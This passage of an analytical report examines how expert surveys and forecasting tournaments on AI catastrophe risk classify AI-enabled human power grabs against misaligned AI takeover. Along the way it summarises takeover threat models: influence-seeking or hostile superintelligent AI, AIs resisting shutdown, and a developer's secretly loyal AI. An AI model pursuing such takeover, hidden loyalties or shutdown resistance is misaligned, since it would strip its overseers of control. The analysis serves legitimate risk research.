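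Grace replies that few respondents dropped out or skipped questions. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. She also calculates that the median would still be 5% if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had belonged to the least worried group. The median is also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who presumably didn't take the survey to promote a cause.

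The order of the questions also helps her case. Half of the respondents rated a list of everyday dangers, including authoritarian rulers, before the survey mentioned extinction. Because respondents were assigned the list at random, and the anonymised answers are public, somebody could check whether seeing it changed answers to the general question. This would be only a rough test of whether people count power grabs, because the list also included ten other scenarios.

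Another criticism is that the estimates may depend heavily on how the question is asked. Karger and colleagues found that college graduates gave estimates of AI extinction risk nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1-in-X". If AI researchers are equally suggestible, "5%" might mean little more than "unlikely, but not impossible". Grace replies that she knows of only one study that found this effect, and that someone who believes the chance is one in a million would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5. Her reply seems right, though the odd result for the loss-of-control question shows that smaller changes in wording can change AI researchers' answers too.

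Grace responds well to doubts about who took part, and fairly well to doubts about whether they meant the numbers they gave. Her replies don't establish which events people were imagining, which she lists among the survey's most serious limitations. She warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead, especially if extinction and disempowerment bring different causes to mind. For example, a researcher who expects no extinction, but sees a 5% chance that somebody will use AI to rule the world forever, could have answered "5%" and been reported in headlines as predicting the end of humanity.

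## What happens when specialists are asked to divide the risk by scenario?

A survey can show more clearly which events people have in mind if respondents have to divide the risk among named scenarios. Researchers have tried this with smaller groups of AI risk specialists, most directly in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 (56%) replied.

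Their main question was conditional. Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and then say how likely it was that each of five scenarios had occurred:

- Superintelligence. A single AI with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little of what we value. The name comes from Nick Bostrom's book.
- Influence-seeking AIs. Developers accidentally train many AIs to seek influence. The AIs later fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
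- Easy-to-measure goals. AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and we permanently lose some influence over the future. Anything that fits the first two scenarios doesn't count.
- War. Developments in AI make a war between humans worse, and people's deliberate actions, such as using nuclear or AI-enabled weapons, cause a catastrophe that wouldn't have happened without AI.
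- Misuse. One or more actors cause the catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI. This excludes misuse in a war that wouldn't have occurred without developments in AI.

The second and third scenarios come from "What failure looks like", an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A sixth option, "other scenarios", was for everything else.

The survey's definition of catastrophe leaves more room for a bloodless dictatorship than the AI Impacts wording does. It counts a catastrophe as "due to AI" if developing, deploying or governing AI differently could have avoided it. It explicitly includes futures in which humanity survives but, because of how it uses AI, we "fall permanently and drastically short of our full potential". A respondent could therefore count one person's rule as a catastrophe if it would waste most of what humanity could have achieved, without having to decide whether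 it disempowers the species.

### Sorting the test cases

| Case | Scenario in the 2020 survey |
|---|---|
| Ruler | Misuse, or war if the ruler wins power in a war that AI brought about |
| Developer | Misuse, perhaps also superintelligence |
| Runaway | Misuse and superintelligence |
| Mass-death | Misuse, or war if the killing takes place in a war that AI brought about |

The rule about war splits power grabs between two scenarios, misuse and war. If a president uses obedient AI to take over the world, it counts as misuse if nobody fights back, but as war if the president's military AI sets off a world war that the president wins. Because of this split, and because misuse also includes catastrophes unrelated to seizing power, such as bioterrorism, neither figure measures the risk of a power grab.

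The rule also allows some cases to fit both scenarios. Suppose two countries would have gone to war even without AI, and one of them uses AI to conquer the world. This fits the war scenario because the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without AI. It also fits the misuse scenario, which excludes only wars that wouldn't have occurred without AI.

The runaway case is a more serious problem because it fits both misuse and misalignment: a person deliberately misused an AI, and an AI with hostile goals ended up ruling the world. Clarke and colleagues wrote rules to separate misuse from war and the three misalignment scenarios from one another, but none to separate misuse from misalignment. The developer case is less ambiguous, but the superintelligence scenario doesn't specify where the AI's hostile goals came from. A respondent might therefore think that an AI secretly built to give one executive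 control of the world fits that scenario, because its goals are hostile to everyone else.

Some respondents may have put coups under "other", especially if the word "misuse" made them think of criminals and terrorists. *AI-Enabled Coups* was published almost five years after the survey. Clarke and colleagues report that most of the "other" scenarios respondents described had never been written up publicly, but they don't say whether any involved a coup.

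In the online discussion of the results, one of the survey's authors acknowledged several limitations, "especially with regards to the mutual exclusivity of different scenarios", and advised readers to treat the results only as signposts. A reader pointed out that the survey's definition of an AI catastrophe technically covered a nuclear war in a world without advanced AI, if a well-aligned AI would have prevented that war. The survey's authors had meant to include such cases but hadn't said so in the instructions, and Daniel Filan, who had taken part, remembered being unsure whether to count them.

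### Why don't the medians add up to 100%?

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". The means were between 15% and 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other".

It is tempting to read the medians as shares of the total risk, with about a tenth of it coming from misuse. But the six medians add up to somewhere between 70% and 82.5%, so between 17.5 and 30 percentage points are missing. The means add up to at least 100%. (The published ranges would allow a total of up to 115%, so some people's answers may not have added up exactly.)

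If each respondent's six answers add up to 100%, the six means must too, because each mean is one scenario's total divided by the number of respondents. The six medians can add up to more or less than 100%, because the respondent who gives the middle answer for one scenario may give an extreme answer for another.

The median shares given to each scenario can add up to much less than 100%. In an invented example, three people divide a risk among three scenarios. Each puts 80% on a different scenario and 10% on each of the other two. Every scenario then gets the answers 80%, 10% and 10%, with a median of 10% and a mean of 33.3%. The means add up to 100%, but the medians add up to only 30% because the single 80% answer doesn't raise a scenario's median.

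The real answers showed a milder version of this pattern. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The high answers raise the means but hardly affect the medians.

It is better to add up each person's answers first and then take the median. Clarke and colleagues did this for the three misalignment scenarios, and the median total was 50%. Adding the three separate medians gives only 30% to 37.5%. Scaling up the medians until they add up to 100% wouldn't solve the problem, since the scaled figures needn't match anyone's views or the average view.

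Because the median total for misalignment is 50%, the median for war, misuse and "other" combined is also 50%. Each respondent's six answers add up to 100%, so someone who gives misalignment a total of *T* gives the other three options 100% − *T*. Subtracting everyone's total from 100% reverses the order of the respondents but leaves the same person in the middle. Subtraction works here, unlike with the AI Impacts figures, because the same people answered every part and their answers had to add up to 100%.

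"Other" was the largest single option and could include further kinds of misalignment, so half the risk didn't necessarily come from humans using AI deliberately. On average, respondents gave war and misuse 15% to 18% each, or 30% to 36% together. The total for power grabs is an unknown part of that, plus any that respondents put under "other" and any runaway cases they put under superintelligence.

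### Turning a share into a probability

These figures are all conditional on a catastrophe. To get the chance that misuse causes one, we also need the chance of a catastrophe, which the same survey asked for separately. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 23%. Multiplying the means gives roughly 3.5% to 4% for misuse.

However, this calculation is correct only if how worried respondents are is unrelated to how they divide the risk. Suppose one respondent sees a 40% chance of catastrophe and attributes 5% of that risk to misuse, which makes a 2% chance of catastrophe from misuse. Another sees a 4% chance and attributes 30% of it to misuse, which makes 1.2%. Their average estimate for misuse is 1.6%, but multiplying their average total (22%) by their average share (17.5%) gives 3.9%. If the most worried people in the real survey were worried mainly about misalignment, the estimate of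 3.5% to 4% is too high. Checking this would require each respondent's answers to both questions, but Clarke and colleagues published only an abbreviated version of the results.

We also shouldn't put much weight on differences of a few percentage points. Respondents rated their confidence in their answers at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant that they had picked at random. About 69% also said that they now thought the superintelligence scenario less likely than they had in their first year in the field.

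### Did the AI do what people wanted?

In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose staff are unusually pessimistic about AI, asked about causes without offering a list of scenarios. His 44 respondents came from a population that included staff at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the funder Open Philanthropy. He asked them two questions about how likely it was that the future would be worth "drastically less than it could have been", each with a different cause:

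- "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research"
- "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended"

The median answer was 20% to the first question and 30% to the second, which had a mean of about 40%.

The second question is almost entirely about misalignment. It excludes the ruler case and the mass-death case, because in both the AI does what the person deploying it wants. It includes the runaway case, in which the AI stops doing what it was told.

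Bensinger's figure probably also includes the developer case. His question was about the people deploying the AI, whereas Shah and colleagues refer to its developer. In this case, the army or ministry deploying the AI believes it serves the state and certainly didn't intend it to hand power to the head of a technology company. So a figure that most readers would take to be the risk of misalignment also covers one kind of deliberate power grab. A respondent could still exclude this case by treating the company head as the real deployer.

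The first question divides the cases by what could prevent them. More technical research might have produced an audit that caught the secret loyalty in the developer case. It is harder to see how such research would stop a president whose AI is openly obedient, unless it led to AI systems that refuse to help with coups and the president agreed to use them.

Bensinger's description of the outcome is broad enough to include many dictatorships. He told a reader that "drastically less" meant a large relative loss. Losing a single galaxy wouldn't count, but losing a tenth of the galaxies humanity could ever reach clearly would. A permanent regime that kept people comfortable but never let them settle other star systems could easily count too.

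We can't find the risk from misuse and war by subtracting Bensinger's figure for misalignment from the overall figure in the 2020 survey, because Bensinger's figure is higher. The 2020 question covered every kind of AI catastrophe, but its median was 10% and its mean 23%, compared with Bensinger's 30% and 40%. As with the loss-of-control question from AI Impacts, the narrower question got the higher answer.

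The two groups of respondents differed a lot. Among those who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the earlier one. The MIRI respondents' mean answer to his second question was 80%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the median was still 26% without MIRI staff and people who named no employer.

Bensinger suggested that the answer format also mattered. He asked people for a number, whereas the 2020 survey gave them a list of percentages with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. He also acknowledged that people who knew his views, or had followed an online discussion of the subject, might have moved their answers towards his.

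### A probability and a set of priorities

A more recent survey mentions power grabs by humans, but not in the question about probability. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. In one question, the organisers asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the range was 5% to 95%.

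This question doesn't mention AI, so the answers can also include nuclear wars and pandemics unrelated to AI. All four test cases could count if they covered the whole world and resulted in "permanent human disempowerment", regardless of the AI's goals or who gave the order.

Respondents' comments show that they read this phrase in different ways, whereas in the AI Impacts survey such ambiguity was only a possibility. One wouldn't call it disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future. Another counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and "few to none of our values are preserved". On either reading, a human dictator who imposed their own values might not count. A third respondent found the phrase hard to define and asked how far "most of us" control what we do with our time even today. That reading would easily include a dictatorship.

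The organisers did separate the two kinds of takeover when they asked whether people working on existential risks should direct more or less effort to various problems. They scored the answers from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, with 43 of the 59 respondents wanting more effort. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected AI to be able to do over 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those who expected this later leaned clearly towards less.

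These scores don't show that the attendees thought human takeover was more likely. Someone who believes that misaligned takeover is five times as likely but already gets twenty times as much attention might want the next researcher to work on coups. One respondent said that all the problems were extremely important and that their answers mainly reflected which ones were neglected. The scores are good evidence that specialists now treat power grabs as a separate problem, but they can't be used to divide up the 25%.

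A critic also questioned whose priorities these were, objecting that the organisers had selected guests partly for sharing a particular set of views, then given them memos by prominent people in that group that promoted work on AI-enabled human takeover. The critic argued that polling these guests afterwards and presenting the result as agreement among the field's leaders would create an echo chamber, and guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. The scoring was also ambiguous, because some respondents may have imagined reallocating a fixed budget while others imagined more money for everything.

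One of the organisers agreed that the guests were a selected group, that the agenda included talks on human takeover, and that some people had answered after reading the memos. But the organiser thought many had answered before reading them, and that plenty had considered the question long before the event. The memo platform also soon switched to ranking memos by attendees' votes, and memos about the risks of aligned AI did well. These points make it less likely that the organisers created the interest in power grabs. They don't answer the objection about who was invited, since people with similar views would also vote for similar memos.

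### A separate probability for power centralisation

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these surveys to publish a probability specifically for power concentration. It used the 24 risk categories of the MIT repository. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. All three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

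The experts estimated probabilities only for risks they knew about. Eighty claimed expertise in power centralisation and 125 in AI pursuing its own goals. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, asked them "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a named risk between 2025 and 2030. They answered by dividing 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a world in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

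The average probabilities of catastrophic harm included the following.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

(The 17% is the 9% plus the reported fall of 8 percentage points.) The gap of about one point is only weak evidence that experts consider power centralisation at least as dangerous as misalignment, because the 95% confidence interval for the 18.0% runs from 12.1% to 24.8% and different groups of experts rated the two risks.

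It is also unclear how much of the 18% concerns seizures of power. Experts saw the repository's description of this category, which also covers inequality. The risk appears as "extreme power centralization" in the study's summary, but the word "extreme" isn't in that description.

The threshold for catastrophe was much lower than in the other surveys. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would a financial loss of $100 billion or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". The ruler case on a world scale clearly meets the last of these. A coup in one country could also qualify. The level below, "severe", includes an "authoritarian takeover", but experts had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, and a coup in a large economy could easily cost $100 billion. So the MIT study, unlike most, probably counts national power grabs as well as global ones.

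The low threshold also includes events that involve no coup. Saeri and colleagues published five comments on power centralisation, chosen partly to represent patterns in the responses. One expert pointed out that the ten largest companies, mostly AI companies, made up 38% of the value of the S&P 500 share index. Others worried about start-ups being squeezed out, poorer countries falling behind, and AI companies buying so much property that living costs rise. The comment closest to describing a power grab was about companies selling personal data to a government that uses it for surveillance. Five comments are too few to show what all the experts were thinking, but they suggest that much of the 18% may be about wealth and market power.

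Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on financial harm because it was easy to quantify. They also suspect authoritarian lock-in is closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. An expert who gave 18% could therefore have meant an 18% chance of a permanent dictatorship, of a very expensive monopoly, or of either.

Power grabs could also appear under several of the other risks. Experts rated each risk separately, so they could count the same event under more than one. A takeover by a ruler using cyberattacks and autonomous weapons fits both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". The second category covers AI systems skilled in political strategy, persuasion or hacking, whether the harm comes from malicious people or from misaligned AI. The runaway case fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "AI pursuing its own goals".

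The study describes this overlap inconsistently. According to its supplementary material, the 24 categories were designed to be mutually exclusive, but a footnote in the main text says that some overlap in practice and that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in two. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, warns against combining the probabilities into one overall figure. Simple addition would fail because experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and those alone add up to at least 180%. Part of the excess could come from separate catastrophes happening in the same five years, and part from experts counting one catastrophe under several headings, but we can't work out how much comes from each using the published averages.

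Even the figure for AI pursuing its own goals may include some power grabs by humans. The scenario's description covers AI systems that violate ethical standards as well as those that defy their designers or users. One expert argued against reading this too narrowly, because a model "may be aligned to its user but not to society". Anyone who agreed could have counted the ruler case in the 17%.

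## What do forecasting tournaments count as a catastrophe caused by AI?

Experts in the MIT study could count a permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe, but participants in forecasting tournaments usually can't. Tournament organisers ask about events that can be checked later, so each question needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a forecast event has happened. Because deaths are easier to check than lost freedom, most tournament questions about AI catastrophe require an enormous number of deaths or the near-total collapse of the economy. A permanent but bloodless dictatorship doesn't qualify.

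### One person in ten

The newest figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the institute repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events a few months or years ahead). In the ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked about a global catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

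Experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe on this scale in two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts' median estimates were as follows.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
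| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are conditional probabilities, so the 10% isn't the experts' overall estimate. For example, if someone gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance, and puts the risk by 2100 at 10% in that scenario and 3% otherwise, their overall estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 3% = 4.4%.

A tenth of the world's population is more than 800 million people. Only India and China have that many, so a ruler who killed everyone in any other country wouldn't meet the threshold. A world government could also kill 1% of humanity every year for decades without meeting it, because only about 5% would die in any five-year period. The ruler and developer cases, in which few people die, fall far below the threshold.

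### Does it matter who gives the order?

The institute describes its AI question as being about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" and also about one that is "AI-related", which could mean different things. Both descriptions fit if a ruler's robots kill a billion people. But if the ruler uses AI to take power and then has ordinary soldiers starve a billion people, the catastrophe is AI-related without being directly caused by AI. Neither description makes clear whether a human may have given the order.

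The forecasters' written reasons suggest that some of them used the broader meaning. Those who blamed AI for a large share of catastrophic risk argued that it was becoming entangled with every possible route to catastrophe, so that one without AI was hard to imagine. This argument works only if AI counts as a cause even when it only contributes. Others rejected the premise and considered the dangers that don't involve AI substantial. The two groups may have disagreed partly about what the question meant.

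Whether experts used the broader or narrower meaning affects how much of the total risk they attributed to AI. If an AI-assisted coup set off a nuclear war, someone using the broader meaning would include the war in AI's share, while someone using the narrower meaning might not. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The institute calculated the share of risk each person attributed to AI, then took the median, which was 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

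Another question in the same wave is better evidence that deliberate use counts. The institute asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, then from autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Fewer mentioned people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

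Forecasters in this survey therefore regarded harm from obedient AI as AI-driven harm. The mass-death case probably also counts towards the 10% figure, at least if AI does the killing, but the evidence for this is indirect.

The 50-death threshold is low enough that even the ruler case might meet it, for example if robots killed fifty guards while storming a palace. But an AI-related plane crash would also meet it, so we can learn almost nothing about coups from the 62%.

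### Counting authoritarian states

The same wave included a question about political power. The Democracy Index, published by a research company called the Economist Intelligence Unit, currently classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expected about the same number in 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, though, experts gave a roughly 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more.

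The question behind the 25% is about how many countries are authoritarian, whatever the cause, so the figure is not an estimate of the risk of AI-enabled power grabs. A country would count if the index reclassified it after a party won an election, jailed its opponents and closed the newspapers, even with little help from AI. Experts who expected more authoritarian states did mention AI, arguing that rapid progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

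The figure also leaves out many power grabs. If a US president used obedient robots to abolish elections, the total would rise only from two to three, so the most widely discussed coup scenario wouldn't be enough by itself. A seizure of power in China or Russia wouldn't change the total at all. If the head of an AI developer controlled the army through hidden loyalties but left the elections and the president in place, the index might not change either.

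The question also does not require the change to be permanent, so a country that was authoritarian in 2040 and democratic again in 2045 would still count.

We can't use these answers to measure how much AI adds to the danger, because the forecast without any assumption about AI progress is a median number of countries, while the 25% is the chance of an unusually high number. An expert whose median forecast is two authoritarian states could still see a 15% or 20% chance of four.

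### Fewer than 5,000 survivors

The institute had already used the panel's catastrophe threshold in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. They discussed their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for good written arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's mind much in four months.

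Besides the 10% question, participants estimated the chance that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". Rose Hadshar, who later co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, summarised the results in a post with the institute. The medians for 2100 were as follows:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
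| AI causing extinction or leaving fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

In both groups, the extinction figure is at most a quarter of the catastrophe figure. Participants apparently thought that most AI catastrophes would leave many survivors. We would expect the same of a murderous dictator. Even killing everyone outside one town of 10,000 people would not meet the extinction threshold.

The extinction question doesn't mention anyone directing the AI. The two main debates that Hadshar summarised were about whether advanced enough AI would arrive in time and whether it would have any plausible way to kill so many people. Both apply to a tyrant's AI as much as to a misaligned one. One argument against extinction was that millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. But when participants discussed why a catastrophe might happen, they focused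 mostly on the AI's own motives, such as whether it would have ill intent, resist being shut down or use up resources humans need. They also debated whether advanced AI would be misaligned and whether humans would let it run critical systems. The argument that came closest to describing a power grab was that AI developers "are not aligned with humanity". Participants who discussed motives therefore seem to have been thinking mainly about misaligned AI, even though the question didn't require it.

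The scoring may have reinforced this. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so for every date after 2030 the organisers rewarded participants who correctly predicted what other participants would answer. Suppose a forecaster privately thinks the main danger is a tyrant with obedient AI, but knows everyone else is worrying about misaligned AI. To predict their answers, the forecaster has to think about the question as they do.

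After the tournament, the organisers asked a version of the question that avoids deciding who is to blame. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. The medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. An extinction that a human ordered would clearly count, but so would one caused by an asteroid strike.

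It is hard to know which group to trust, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two did about equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

### A collapse that lasts a million years

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The "concerned" group consisted of 11 experts, and the "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that over eight weeks, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

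Their definition of existential catastrophe is much narrower than the usual one. It requires one of three things:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- The world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years.
- The human population stays below one million for at least a million years.

Either kind of collapse has to begin before 2100. The organisers wanted to include permanent dystopias, but struggled to write satisfactory criteria for them.

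A catastrophe counts as caused by AI if more than 80% of a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, would believe that it wouldn't have happened without AI developments after 2022. This rule doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, so it treats a tyrant's AI and a misaligned AI the same way. Discussing a question about AI killing 60% of humanity, one participant, writing as "Blake", thought that a new virus made by "bad actors" using AI would probably count, and so would a nuclear war that began because AI had shifted the balance of power.

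Unlike the catastrophe question, one of the organisers' shorter-term questions has a note that excludes intentional human direction. The question was whether, by 2030, an AI would have "autonomously and intentionally" changed or heavily influenced the result of a democratic election. If a president had AI rig an election, that would therefore not count.

All four test cases could therefore pass the test for cause, but the ruler and developer cases fail the test for outcome. A dictatorship with robot factories could be far richer than today's world. One participant calculated that an economy below $1 trillion would be more than 99% smaller than the current one, which would imply that at least 85% of people had died and the rest had almost no economic power.

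Even a takeover that caused mass death would usually not count. If a ruler killed 90% of humanity, about 800 million people would be left, well above the population threshold. They could keep the economy above $1 trillion by producing about $1,250 each per year.

Many misaligned takeovers would not count either. One concerned participant cut their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to scenarios in which AI takes over but people don't immediately go extinct. They put the chance of such a takeover at 10%. The 20% therefore leaves out some of the misaligned takeovers that participants considered possible.

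Whether a takeover by a runaway AI counts as a catastrophe also depends on whose production is counted. For a separate question about economic growth, the organisers excluded production "by AI not under the control of humans". This exclusion does not appear in the rules for the catastrophe question. If it applied there too, an AI that seized every factory could cause an "economic collapse" even while output soared. A ruler who seized the factories with an AI that still obeyed would not cause a collapse in this way, because a human would still control them.

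### Where would a comfortable dictatorship go?

After a participant suggested asking about a wider range of futures, Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups to divide their probabilities for 2100 among ten outcomes and "other", which were meant to be mutually exclusive. "Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and well-being meant how people in the median country rate their own lives on a scale from 0 to 10. In 2020–2022 the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

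| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Humans intentionally use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Powerful AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| Population falls below half its 2023 level, because of AI or humans using it | 5% | 1% |
| Well-being above 8, no such fall in population | 38% | 13.5% |
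| Well-being from 4 to 8, no such fall in population | 10% | 25.5% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly because humans intentionally use AI to cause great harm | 2% | 4% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly because of AI without intentional human direction | 1% | 2.5% |
| Powerful AI exists but isn't widely deployed | 4% | 20.4% |
| Powerful AI isn't developed | 12% | 10% |
| Other | 4% | 1% |

The seventh outcome comes closest to an AI-enabled power grab. Its example is somebody creating a global surveillance dystopia, and the word "intentionally" applies whether that person heads a government or an AI company.

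The sceptics' median probability for a human-made dystopia was 4%, compared with 2% in the concerned group. With only about ten people in each group, we shouldn't make much of that difference. But the sceptics' 4% is also over 30 times their 0.12% for an existential catastrophe, and that gap is far too big to dismiss in the same way. Someone who knows only the 0.12% would wrongly conclude that the sceptics see almost no serious danger from AI by 2100.

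However, the outcome includes only *miserable* dictatorships. If the ruler gives everybody good healthcare and a generous income, and they rate their lives at 8.5, the case falls under the outcome with the highest well-being, which Rosenberg and colleagues summarise as powerful AI being developed and "everything goes fine". Subjects who are afraid to complain, or who believe the ruler's propaganda, might also rate their lives highly. Some unknown part of the concerned group's 38% for a good future could therefore involve permanent rule by one person.

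Most national power grabs wouldn't count either, because well-being is measured by the median country's score. If a dictator made everyone in the United States miserable, the median would barely change. Nearly half the world's countries could fall below 4 while the median stayed above it.

The survey is clearer than most about the runaway case, in which a human begins a takeover and an AI finishes it. Because the survey uses the word "mainly", forecasters must choose between human intentions and AI acting without direction, though they could still disagree about which applies. If most people die but some survive, forecasters don't have to choose, because a single outcome covers population falls from either cause. That outcome also includes a ruler who kills more than half of humanity. A ruler who killed only a quarter would fall under one of the well-being outcomes.

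The concerned group's separate medians for the six bad outcomes (the three kinds of extinction, the fall in population and the two kinds of very low well-being) add up to 23.5%. But when participants gave one probability for any of the six happening before 2100, the group's median was 35%. The 2020 survey of specialists had a similar mismatch. For the sceptics, the two methods give almost the same result, 7.56% and 7.6%.

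The groups' estimates for a thousand-year period were much closer. The concerned group's median chance that none of the six bad outcomes would happen was 60%, and the sceptics' was 70%, which gives the widely quoted totals of 40% and 30%. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over later centuries. But these totals combine human misuse, misalignment and accidents, so they don't show that the groups agreed about any one of them.

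Participants also estimated when AI would have "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The median year was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. This question is closer to being about who is in control, and it would probably exclude the ruler case while a human was still making the decisions. But some participants didn't consider such a change bad, so neither date is a forecast of a catastrophe.

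### Restrictions instead of deaths

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find events that would give early warning of AI-caused extinction. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and wrote 75 questions based on what they said. One describes an "administrative disempowerment warning shot". According to their summary, it happens if AI systems in any country do at least one of the following by 2030:

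- freeze assets that affect at least 1% of the population or amount to at least 0.5% of GDP, for over a year
- prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months or more
- limit internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months or more
- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for a year or more.

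This is the only question here based on power over people's daily lives, and the only one under which a bloodless coup in a small country could count. The summary doesn't specify whether a human told the AI to impose the restrictions. It would count if a president had AI lock opponents' bank accounts, and it might also count if a faulty fraud detector locked them.

Still, the criteria don't match a seizure of power very well. An established police state could meet them by having an AI enforce its existing travel bans, even though nobody had seized power. And a president could rule permanently without freezing any accounts. If robots surrounded the legislature and the president then cancelled all future elections, it isn't clear that AI would have prevented anyone from taking part in an election, because none would be held.

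McCaslin and colleagues then measured how much each event would change forecasters' minds about extinction, taking into account how likely they thought the event was. Across eight forecasters, nearly all of them official superforecasters, administrative disempowerment provided an average of 3.55% of the greatest possible amount of information about whether AI would cause extinction. Only an event in which AI caused large-scale deaths and the response was ineffectual scored higher, at 6.34%.

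Raising an estimate of misalignment risk after a catastrophe caused by AI may make sense if the AI acted by itself. If it was obeying a president, the event would be strong evidence that presidents can use AI to control people, but much weaker evidence that AI will escape human control. Forecasters who raised their estimate in that case could be mistaking a human power grab for a sign of misalignment.

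The extinction question requires the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as "a proximate cause". An AI that did the killing on a ruler's orders could be a proximate cause. But the question excludes any takeover in which the ruler leaves 5,000 or more people alive.

### Has an obedient AI failed?

In the *Ragnarök Question Series* on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, a user named Tamay asked whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to "an artificial intelligence failure-mode". According to Hadshar, the AI catastrophe in this series reduces the human population by more than 10%. By October 2024, 368 people had made forecasts, with a median of 35% and a mean of 40.2%.

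The 35% is conditional on a catastrophe happening, so it is AI's share of the danger, not the chance of an AI catastrophe.

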